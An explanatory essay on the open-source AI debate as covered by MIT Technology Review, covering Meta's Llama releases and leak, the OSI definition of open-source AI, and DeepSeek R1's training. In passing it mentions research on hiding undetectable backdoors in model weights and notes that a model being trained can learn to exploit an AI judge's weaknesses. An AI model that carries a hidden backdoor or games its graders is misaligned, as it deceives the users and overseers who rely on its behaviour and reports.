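# MIT Technology Review's coverage of the open-source AI model debate

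## Meta's Llama and the dependence of open models on large companies

MIT Technology Review is a bimonthly science and technology magazine based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was founded in 1899 and is wholly owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Since 2022 its reporters have covered a dispute over whether companies that build AI models should give them away or keep them private. The dispute mostly concerns large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word.

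Such a model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what it writes in response to a given input. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Developers set their values through training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, software runs the model on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right next word more likely. This takes a great many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) weeks or months. In fine-tuning, someone trains an existing model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that a program that merely continues text learns to hold a conversation. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining does because it starts from what the model has already learned.

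An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface, on terms the developer can change. The magazine's writers usually call open-weight models "open-source", though the meaning of that term is still disputed. Open weights appeal to small groups because the developer has already paid for the pretraining, but those groups then rely on the developer to pay for it again.

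### OPT-175B and the LLaMA leak

In the magazine's early coverage, the large company behind open models was Meta, the owner of Facebook. Will Douglas Heaven reported in *Meta has built a massive new language AI* (3 May 2022) that Meta's AI laboratory was sharing a model, Open Pretrained Transformer or OPT-175B, with outside researchers. It had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a paid service without releasing the weights or the code. Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, said the team had also aimed to match GPT-3's accuracy and toxicity, so that researchers would have a comparable model to study. Meta released its code too, along with a logbook of more than 100 pages in which the engineers recorded every bug, crash and reboot during training from October 2021 to January 2022.

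Heaven called this the first time that any researcher who wanted a fully trained large language model could have one. Meta's own announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), limits the "first" to systems of this size, and smaller open models already existed. Researchers also had to apply for the full model, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta offered only smaller versions, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for direct download. Heaven's phrase "giving it away" describes those versions better than it describes OPT-175B.

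Meta released its next model, LLaMA, in much the same way on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, with the code public and the weights reserved for researchers whom Meta approved. Heaven reported in *The open-source AI boom is built on Big Tech's handouts*, MIT Technology Review (2023), that within days someone had posted the full model on the internet forum 4chan, with instructions for running it. Pineau told him that she still thought the restricted release had been the right choice for that model, and that such leaks made further releases harder.

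The leak mattered more than OPT-175B had, because LLaMA was small enough for ordinary people to use. A timeline in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) dates the leak to 3 March. By 12 March a hobbyist had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though too slowly to be useful. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA it had fine-tuned to follow instructions. By 18 March another developer had a compressed LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook without a GPU.

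### The argument of May 2023

Heaven's feature appeared on 12 May 2023, ten weeks after the leak. He thought the boom was real and mostly welcome, since wider access brings in new ideas and helps people find flaws, but he also thought the boom could end quickly.

Heaven begins his argument by noting that few of the new models were built from scratch. Alpaca was LLaMA with extra training. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, had launched HuggingChat, which it presented as an open alternative to ChatGPT. HuggingChat ran on Open Assistant, a model adapted from LLaMA with the help of about 13,000 volunteers. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, had pretrained its own model, StableLM, but on the Pile, a free collection of text from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Heaven that only a handful of organisations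 had pretrained such models, and she expected most developers to keep adapting those organisations' work.

(Some of the launch dates in the feature look a month early. Heaven gives 25 March for HuggingChat and 19 March for StableLM. Yet he also puts the release of Open Assistant about a month before his own article, and the timeline that Patel and Ahmad published has it on 15 April, so a chatbot that runs on it can hardly date from March. The same days in April would fit, and nothing in the argument depends on them.)

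EleutherAI owed nothing to Meta, but it got its start because another large developer, OpenAI, disclosed how it had built a model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 when it announced the model in 2020, but it described the construction in enough detail for outsiders to copy. Biderman, who could easily spare 10 or 20 hours a week in the middle of the pandemic, decided to try with a few others. They first assembled the Pile, a data set to rival the text that OpenAI had used, and released it at the end of 2020. Then they pretrained models on it. Heaven writes that EleutherAI would not exist if OpenAI had been as secretive in 2020 as it was by 2023.

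Most groups could not pretrain the largest models themselves. Biderman put their practical ceiling at roughly 6 to 10 billion parameters, against 65 billion for the largest LLaMA and 175 billion for GPT-3. Besides the expense, a large model has to run across many GPUs at once, and connecting them takes specialised engineering. Training also breaks down more often as models grow, and each restart adds to the cost. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B shows that even one of the richest companies in the world struggled with these crashes. EleutherAI's largest model took three and a half months to train. A cloud computing company sponsored the run, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000, a sum that Biderman considered a lot for a university group. The ceiling is one practitioner's estimate, and Heaven notes that it moves as the technology advances. *Open for Business* (2023), a paper on the political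 economy of open AI, supports the general picture, finding that a few large technology companies held most of the costly resources for building AI systems.

Heaven relied on the few suppliers' own accounts of whether they would keep releasing models. Asked whether Meta would keep to its policy for the next five years, Pineau answered, "I don't know, because AI is moving so quickly." If the risks grew, she said, Meta would restrict its models to known academic partners, under confidentiality agreements that would stop them from building anything with the model. She reasoned that a very large company has more to lose than a start-up if a release goes badly. OpenAI had already become less open. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training data and training method. Without those details, nobody could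 do with GPT-4 what EleutherAI had done with GPT-3.

Heaven concluded that open developers might be left adapting the last generation of models while the real advances happened behind closed doors. This claim is narrower than the headline. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so if a supplier changes its mind, developers lose the next model but keep the current one. The word "handouts" doesn't quite fit LLaMA either, because Meta had given it to approved researchers, and much of the boom came from people who had it only because of the leak.

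### The Google memo

Heaven was partly responding to a memo published the week before. According to *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, had posted it on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues had shared it thousands of times before it became public. Patel and Ahmad published it for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis on 4 May but said they disagreed with it. Google told the magazine that an employee had written the memo but that it was not an official strategy document.

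Sernau warned his colleagues that while Google and OpenAI competed with each other, "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch." He meant open-source developers, who he said were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. His main evidence was the low price of adapting LLaMA. Vicuna, from a group of universities, had cost $300 to train. Berkeley's Koala had cost $100, and human judges rated more than half of its answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's.

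Much of the saving came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA keeps the original matrix *W* fixed and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million entries. If *B* is 4,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,000, the correction has only 64,000 numbers to train, 250 times fewer. Thinner matrices reduce the number further, and Sernau put the possible reduction at several thousand times. People could also stack corrections and share them separately from Meta's weights.

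The formula shows why Sernau and Heaven disagreed about the same projects. LoRA makes *BA* cheap to train but does not reduce the cost of pretraining *W*. Based on the figures in the two pieces, EleutherAI's largest pretraining run would have cost between 1,300 and 4,000 times as much as fine-tuning Vicuna or Koala. Sernau had strong evidence about competition over what people do with a good pretrained model once they have it, but Heaven was asking where the next such model would come from.

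Sernau had a partial answer. He pointed out that the chip company Cerebras had trained its own open models from scratch, and concluded that the community no longer depended on LLaMA. He added that Open Assistant's data also worked with Pythia, an EleutherAI model, which gave developers a fully open alternative. Both points weaken the claim that open models depended on Meta alone, but they do less against the broader claim that open models depend on large companies, because Cerebras is a company with its own hardware and EleutherAI needed a sponsor. Sernau also did not count Vicuna's dependence on ChatGPT, though it appears in his memo. Vicuna's makers had fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, so its apparent quality came in part from a closed model.

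It was unclear how good the open models were. The claim that Vicuna had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard relied on grades from GPT-4, a method that Sernau himself called suspect. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, told Heaven that StableLM did not come close to GPT-4.

The feature underrates how much Meta gains from open models. Sernau called Meta the one clear winner of the leak, because outsiders were improving its architecture for free and the company could use their work in its products. That gives Meta a reason to keep releasing open models, even if it worries about misuse.

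### What Meta did next

For two years Sernau's reading fitted Meta's behaviour better than Heaven's did. On 18 July 2023, about two months after the feature, Meta released Llama 2 and let businesses use it free, under a custom licence with some restrictions, rather than narrowing access. *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (Axios, 2023) described the release as a way for Meta to attract developers and offer an alternative to OpenAI. Meta would also earn money from paid versions hosted by cloud companies.

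Melissa Heikkilä covered the launch of Llama 2 in *Meta's latest AI model is free for all* (July 2023). Meta had earlier taken Galactica, a language model for science, offline after three days, and politicians had criticized the LLaMA leak. Meta responded by training Llama 2 on 40% more data than before, leaving out its own users' data, and fine-tuning it on feedback from human annotators. The model still produced offensive text. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the work at Meta, argued for more openness because outside developers would find Llama 2's security flaws. Two months earlier, his colleague Pineau had described the risk of misuse as a reason to be less open.

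A year later, in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Llama 3.1 405B as "the first frontier-level open source AI model". It had at least 40 times as many parameters as Biderman had thought most groups could manage. Heaven's warning would have been wrong as a forecast for the next year or two. But open models' dependence on large companies had, if anything, grown, because hardly anyone else could have trained such a model.

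Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again with downloadable weights, but then changed its policy. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that by July Zuckerberg was saying Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. Safety was probably not the only reason. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, write that the Llama family had underwhelmed Silicon Valley and that Meta then changed direction and hired a new team of researchers. That team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, produced a new family of models called Muse.

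In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg acknowledged the interruption in open releases, writing that with the new laboratory running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model light enough for a personal computer, the same day. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), called its licence "permissive." Outside developers had waited sixteen months for an open release in Meta's main line of language models.

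They have since received a much larger model, though not Meta's best. Axios reported in August that Meta would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta released two newer models before doing so. The first, Muse Spark 1.3, appeared at the beginning of September, and the company would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, which it described as its most capable series and offered through its own API (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

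Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, apparently the version it had promised in August. According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for any one piece of text, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in Kitson (2026), *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, that Muse Wonder will stay closed for reasons of security and performance.

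As of late October 2026, Meta decides model by model whether to release the weights, and it withholds those of its strongest model. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also gives the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check each model against them. The essay contains a commercial reason for holding the newest model back, since Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable". He also warns against laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta can answer that anyone may pay to use Muse Wonder, but paid access doesn't let developers adapt its weights or run it independently.

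This is close to what Heaven had feared, though milder and about three years later. Open developers have a far better model than LLaMA, and it trails Meta's best by one tier and about six weeks, counting from Muse Spark 1.3. Pineau's alternative of confidential access for a few academics never came about. But the sixteen-month gap shows that Meta had complete control over the timing, and a community with no other source of large pretrained models would have had to wait.

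By 2026, the open-source community had other sources of models. In 2023, Biderman knew of only one group comparable to EleutherAI, and it was in China. In 2026, Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable *American* open-weight model. *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (AFP, Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the launch as an attempt to catch up with Chinese laboratories, which had become major suppliers since 2023.

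## What counts as open-source AI

Meta calls its Llama models open source, but many people in the open-source software movement object because Meta limits what users may do with Llama and keeps its training data private. Edd Gent laid out the positions in *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (25 March 2024). Rhiannon Williams and James O'Donnell later reported a proposed definition in *We finally have a definition for open-source AI* (22 August 2024).

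The proposal came from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that has maintained the Open Source Definition since 1998. Most of the software industry uses that definition to decide whether a program is open source. To define open-source AI, the OSI assembled about 70 researchers, lawyers, policymakers and activists, along with people from Meta, Google and Amazon.

### Why the software test does not carry over

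Programmers write software as source code, and anyone who has that code can study the program, change it and build a new version. The Open Source Definition therefore requires developers to supply the source code, and forbids licences that restrict what people use the program for.

A model has no single equivalent of source code, because software computes its weights from the training data. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, told Gent that changing a model might require the weights, the training data, the code that prepared the data, the code that ran the training or the model's architecture, depending on the goal. Someone who wants a chatbot to write like a lawyer can fine-tune the weights and needs little else. A researcher who wants to check whether the training data included the answers to an exam needs that data. A developer who wants to remove some documents and retrain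 the model needs all five, plus the money for another training run.

### The dispute over data

Gent found that data was the biggest point of disagreement. The major companies had released pretrained models without the data used to train them. Zuzanna Warso, director of research at the nonprofit Open Future, argued that withholding something so important went against the spirit of open source. She also doubted that anyone could really study a model without knowing what its developer had trained it on.

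Roman Shaposhnik, who runs the open-source AI company Ainekko, replied that developers were already adapting Llama 2 and sharing the results without Meta's data. "Is it half-open? Is it ajar?" he asked. He proposed that companies share any training data that was already public, such as Wikipedia and the web pages collected by Common Crawl, so that outsiders could build a reasonable approximation of the model. This would help researchers but leave out the data that companies guard most closely. Warso pointed out that good training data is scarce and gives large firms an advantage.

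Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, took a middle position. He considered a full description of the data the bare minimum but accepted that a stricter rule might not have broad appeal.

Some developers also have legal reasons for withholding data. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI told Gent that nobody knew whether training on scraped writing and art infringed copyright, which made developers wary of disclosing what they had used. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wrote in *On the current definition of open-source AI*, on his blog Interconnects, that a definition cannot require developers to break the law, and that republishing copyrighted or personal data might be illegal. Ai2 publishes its training data, but Lambert said only some of its Dolma data set was entirely clear of these legal questions.

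### Why companies want the label

Warso used the term "open washing" for the practice of taking credit for openness without providing much of it. The open-source label is good publicity and can also attract outside developers, whose work makes a company's products more useful. Google attracted developers this way with Android, and Zuckerberg has told investors he expects similar benefits for Meta.

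The European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers had just passed, added a legal incentive by exempting some open-source projects from its stricter requirements. Developers of qualifying models can skip some technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They have to publish a summary of the training data but not the data itself, so a model can be open source under the Act and fail to meet a stricter definition.

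Sarah Myers West, a co-author of *Open for Business*, asked Gent what openness was supposed to achieve, such as safety, academic research or more competition. The answer affects what developers need to release. Academics studying how models learn need the data, while a start-up building a product may need only good weights and a licence that allows commercial use. Neither kind of release gives a small company the computing power to train a leading model, and Myers West considered that lack a more basic barrier. Maffulli did not want the OSI to judge what people should use AI for, saying, "It's not our job." Warso thought this neutrality was a myth that kept a loose coalition together.

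### Licences with conditions

Llama 2 and Google's first Gemma models failed the older software test, regardless of the question of data, because their licences restricted use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, as quoted by a participant in an OSI forum thread about a draft of the new definition, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. Llama 4 kept that limit, according to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). Its licence also requires products to display "Built with Llama" and anyone distributing a derived model to start its name with "Llama".

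Other restrictions have ethical motives. In 2022 a group of researchers introduced Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let developers prohibit particular uses. Danish Contractor, one of their creators, told Gent that he would hate to see his work used harmfully. He and his colleagues found RAIL on 28% of the models they analysed on Hugging Face. These licences are not open source by the OSI's standard either.

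Luis Villa, a lawyer and co-founder of the software company Tidelift, worried that many slightly different licences would make it hard to combine projects. He also predicted that if the community did not agree on a definition soon, Zuckerberg would supply one because he "has a very big megaphone". Four months later, Zuckerberg published his essay calling Llama 3.1 405B open source.

### From the August draft to version 1.0

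The OSI set up four working groups to decide what developers should release, and each group examined one AI system. The volunteers in each group voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share that system. As the OSI explains in *How was Open Source AI defined?*, a component counted as required if it received more than twice the average number of votes, and as not required if it received less than half the average. The volunteers ranked the code for training and data processing above the data sets. The vote shows what they considered necessary, but it did not test what people can do with a model when the data is missing.

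Williams and O'Donnell were reporting on version 0.0.9, which the OSI had published for comment. Lambert called it misleading to say there was now a single definition, since the stable version was due in October and would probably change later too. He was right about the headline, but the article opened more carefully, with "we may finally have an answer". The final version kept the four freedoms the article described and the decision not to require the training data itself.

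The OSI changed the definition's wording on data between drafts. The August draft asked for enough information for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". In October, the first release candidate dropped that phrase and added a list of what developers must disclose. A second candidate changed a "detailed" description of the data to a "complete" one, and required the code to show how the developer had filtered the data. These changes made it harder for developers to meet the definition with a general summary of their data. The OSI's press release for the finished definition still quotes Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, using the August wording.

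The OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. An open-source AI system must give everyone the freedom to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also provide three things:

- Data information: a complete description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must list all publicly available data and all data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it.
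- Code: the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under a licence that the OSI has approved.
- Parameters: the weights, under terms that the OSI has approved.

The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter about data than its definition. It requires developers to share any data that others may legally copy and pass on, while the definition only requires them to list public data and say where to get it.

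### The definition applied to four models

During the drafting, volunteers checked several models against the definition. Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's older T5 passed. Llama 2 failed, as did Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The OSI says these results are not certifications. Its published list does not include Gemma or DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, so the verdicts on those two below come from comparing what their developers released with the text of version 1.0.

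| | Llama | Gemma | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Public | Public, including checkpoints |
| Terms for the weights | Meta's own, with restrictions | Google's own until Gemma 4, then Apache 2.0 | MIT licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Data information | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Full training data |
| Full training and data-processing code | No | No | No | Yes |
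| Meets version 1.0 | No | No | No | Yes |

Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence are standard, OSI-approved software licences. Google adopted Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in April 2026, as the website Intelligibberish (2026) reported. DeepSeek's R1 had a permissive licence from the start, but it still does not qualify as open-source AI because DeepSeek did not release the training data or the full training code. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing parts.

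Lambert pointed out that the test also covers whatever a developer builds on. A fine-tuned model cannot qualify if the original model does not, even when the new data is public. Alpaca fails because LLaMA does, and many other projects from the 2023 boom would fail too. He thought the same should apply to a model trained on a larger one's output. If Google published Gemma's pretraining data but withheld the larger model used to train it, he would still not call Gemma open source.

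### Objections to the definition

Several critics thought the OSI had conceded too much on data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which he regards as a neural network's source code. A participant in the OSI's forum compared AI models with PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. He said he could rebuild PostgreSQL from its source code if every running copy disappeared, but nobody could reproduce a model's lost weights without the training data. Another participant cited research showing that a developer can hide an undetectable backdoor in a model, which makes it risky to trust weights that nobody can rebuild.

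The OSI replied that training differs from compiling a program, because even a model's creators have trouble reproducing the model exactly. It also argued that a rule requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine, where hospitals cannot publish patient records. Hospitals could still publicly describe their data in enough detail for another hospital to assemble similar data.

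That is a good argument about modifying models, since people often fine-tune them without the original data. It is weaker about studying them, as an example from the OSI itself shows. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A developer can meet version 1.0 of the definition without publishing either in full. Warso's organisation gave the definition a mixed review in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024). It valued the definition mainly for making clear what does not count as open source, and considered the question of data sharing unsettled.

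The lawyer Kyle Mitchell objected to the OSI's authority rather than its position on data. In *Open Source When We Say So*, he noted that the definition requires "OSI-approved" terms. In software, a licence that gave the necessary freedoms was open source whether or not the OSI had approved it. Under the new wording, if a developer released all the data, code and weights under a new licence that allowed everything, the system would still not qualify until the OSI approved the licence.

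The OSI says it will review only legal documents, not individual AI systems. Williams and O'Donnell had reported a broader plan in August, under which the OSI would publish a list of models that met the definition and flag models wrongly labelled open source. The narrower role does not address Mitchell's complaint, which was about the approval of licences.

Meta, which had told the magazine in March that it supported the OSI's effort, rejected the resulting definition. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), adding that older definitions did not cover the complexity of current models. That is a fair point about data, and the OSI had started the project for much the same reason, but it does not explain Meta's 700-million-user limit, which would also break the open-source rules for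 ordinary software. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI answered that it had criticised Meta's use of the term "open source" before the new definition existed.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Licences have become more open, but training data mostly remains private. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the OSI reported that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey had OSI-approved licences, but cautioned that this did not mean they met its AI definition. Mozilla then checked sixteen notable open releases for the September edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the information about data that the OSI requires. Some models are fully open, including OLMo and a Swiss national model that Mozilla praises in the same report, but they are not typical of the best-known releases. Meta's Muse Spark Open also has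 the older problem of a licence that limits commercial use.

Mitchell predicted that criticism from the OSI would not change much while so much money was at stake, and so far he has been right about data. Lambert never expected the definition to change what companies sold. He thought it would be more useful to lawmakers, who need to know which models an exemption covers.

Mozilla supported the OSI's work in 2024 but now also promotes another approach. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), Mark Surman described a framework that rates data, code, weights and documentation separately instead of calling a whole system open or closed. This describes R1 better than simply saying it isn't open source, because it separates DeepSeek's permissive licence from its undisclosed data. But the framework deliberately sets no minimum, so a lawmaker who wants to exempt open-source models would still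 have to decide how much openness is enough.

The magazine's own use of "open source" has been inconsistent. Gent was careful to write that Meta "referred to" Llama 2 as open source. Heaven had used the term for LLaMA in 2023, when Meta officially gave the weights only to approved researchers, and in January 2025 the magazine introduced R1 as an open-source model. The loose usage does little harm in R1's case for readers who want to know whether they can download and adapt the model. It is more misleading in stories about dependence on large companies, because outsiders with a model's data and code can train a successor if they find the money, while those with only the weights must first reconstruct the data and code. By 2026 the magazine's reporters were writing "open-weight" in articles about Chinese models, though the headlines still used "open-source".

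## DeepSeek and the spread of Chinese open models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, and published a paper on how it was trained. OpenAI had launched the best-known reasoning model, o1, the previous autumn, and had kept its weights and training method private. A week after R1's release, investors began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had assumed, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, which Project Syndicate (2025) called a record.

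### The articles of January 2025

Caiwei Chen argued in *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions* (24 January 2025) that American export controls were not working as intended. Since October 2022 the US government had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In Chen's view, the shortage had pushed Chinese start-ups to use their chips more efficiently and to pool their work. Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee, told her that the company had reworked its training to suit Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, which ran at half the speed of Nvidia's top products. DeepSeek itself claimed that R1 equalled o1, based on benchmark scores.

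The article also gives good reasons to doubt its headline. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs a hedge fund that had stocked up on Nvidia's A100 chips before the US banned their export to China. The Chinese outlet 36Kr put the stock at more than 10,000 chips, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put it at 50,000 or more. Liang had told 36Kr that Chinese companies might need up to four times as much computing power as their rivals to get the same results. DeepSeek had worked around the controls with chips it bought before the rules tightened, and those chips become less useful every year as they age.

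A week later Will Douglas Heaven published *How DeepSeek ripped up the AI playbook* (31 January 2025). He argued that reasoning models were much easier to build than people had thought, and that other companies would copy DeepSeek now that it had explained its methods. He relied mostly on people who build AI products. Itamar Friedman, a former Alibaba research director who now runs the coding company Qodo, thought the big step was cutting down on human feedback. Heaven also noted that a Microsoft team in Asia had announced a similarly trained model two weeks before R1.

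### How R1 learned to reason

Heaven skipped the details of the algorithm, which DeepSeek calls Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it fully. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained, and gave the model problems with answers that a computer can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program scored each answer by comparing the final result with the known solution or, for code, by running it against a set of tests. The model also earned points for putting its working in the right place, but not for the quality of the working itself.

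The program then compares each score with the others for the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the answer's score, *m* is the group's average score, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the first answer's wording more likely and the other three less likely, within limits on how much one step can change the model. If three answers had been right, each right answer would have received only about +0.58, so a right answer has more effect when right answers are rare. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from that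 problem.

The older standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek saved that computation by using the group's average score instead. Heaven called this an educated guess, which slightly understates it, because the average is calculated from the scores of actual answers.

The first model trained this way was R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

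Guo and colleagues built R1 by starting again from V3-Base. Heaven wrote, incorrectly, that DeepSeek had produced it by training R1-Zero on a small set of human examples. R1-Zero generated draft solutions, and the team kept the correct, readable ones. DeepSeek's V3 chatbot helped rewrite them, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples, then put it through further rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) and fine-tuning. For writing and other tasks that a program can't mark, the team used models as judges, but only briefly, because the model being trained can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

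The method needs a good model to start from. The team credits V3-Base's pretraining, which included a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose, but R1 may have benefited from a closed competitor's models, as Vicuna did in 2023.

### The $5.6 million and the six smaller models

Much of the excitement was about a training cost of $5.6 million. Quartz correctly reported this as DeepSeek's own figure for V3, the model R1 was built on, and put it at less than 6% of the cost of training GPT-4. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total covers V3's final training run, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out, as well as salaries and the price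 of the chips. It also excludes the training that turned V3-Base into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. A rival with the training method and a suitable model could therefore add reasoning quite cheaply, but building a company like DeepSeek would have cost more than $5.6 million.

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. Chen described them as small enough to run on laptops, which is true of most of them but a stretch for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, a technique known as distillation, rather than by cutting down R1 itself. Part of the release therefore still relied on Meta's pretraining. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) writes that many Chinese laboratories had built their first models on Llama and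 its architecture.

### The articles of 2026

A year after R1, Chen wrote in *What's next for Chinese open-source AI* (12 February 2026) that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading Western models at a fraction of the cost. Her newest example was Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, which came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus on some early benchmarks at about a seventh of the price. She also reported that Qwen had overtaken Llama in total downloads from Hugging Face. As evidence of use in Silicon Valley, she cited Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that a start-up pitching with open models had about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. This is one investor's impression, and it excludes start-ups that use closed models.

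*China's open-source bet* (21 April 2026) is a short entry in the magazine's list of ten things that matter in AI. TechTarget, which covered the list, summarised the entry as saying that excitement about DeepSeek might have worn off, but that DeepSeek had started a chain of open products and a way of doing business unlike Silicon Valley's. The companies had varied reasons for releasing open models, most of which came before any government plan, though the word "bet" suggests a single national decision.

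### How close the open models are

Together, the four articles imply that DeepSeek changed the argument about openness, in part by showing that a free model could nearly equal the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a combined index of tests and the public release of the weights of a model with the same score.

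| Model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By this measure, R1 was further behind than Llama 3.1 405B had been six months earlier. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI launched o1-preview, an early and weaker version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Meta had already shown that a free model could come close to the best closed models. DeepSeek did the same for reasoning and explained its method.

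The gap has stayed at a few months since then. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown from 64 days to 93 over the previous month because no better open model had appeared. Mozilla cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI that puts the average gap at about four months. These figures compare models that the public can use, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

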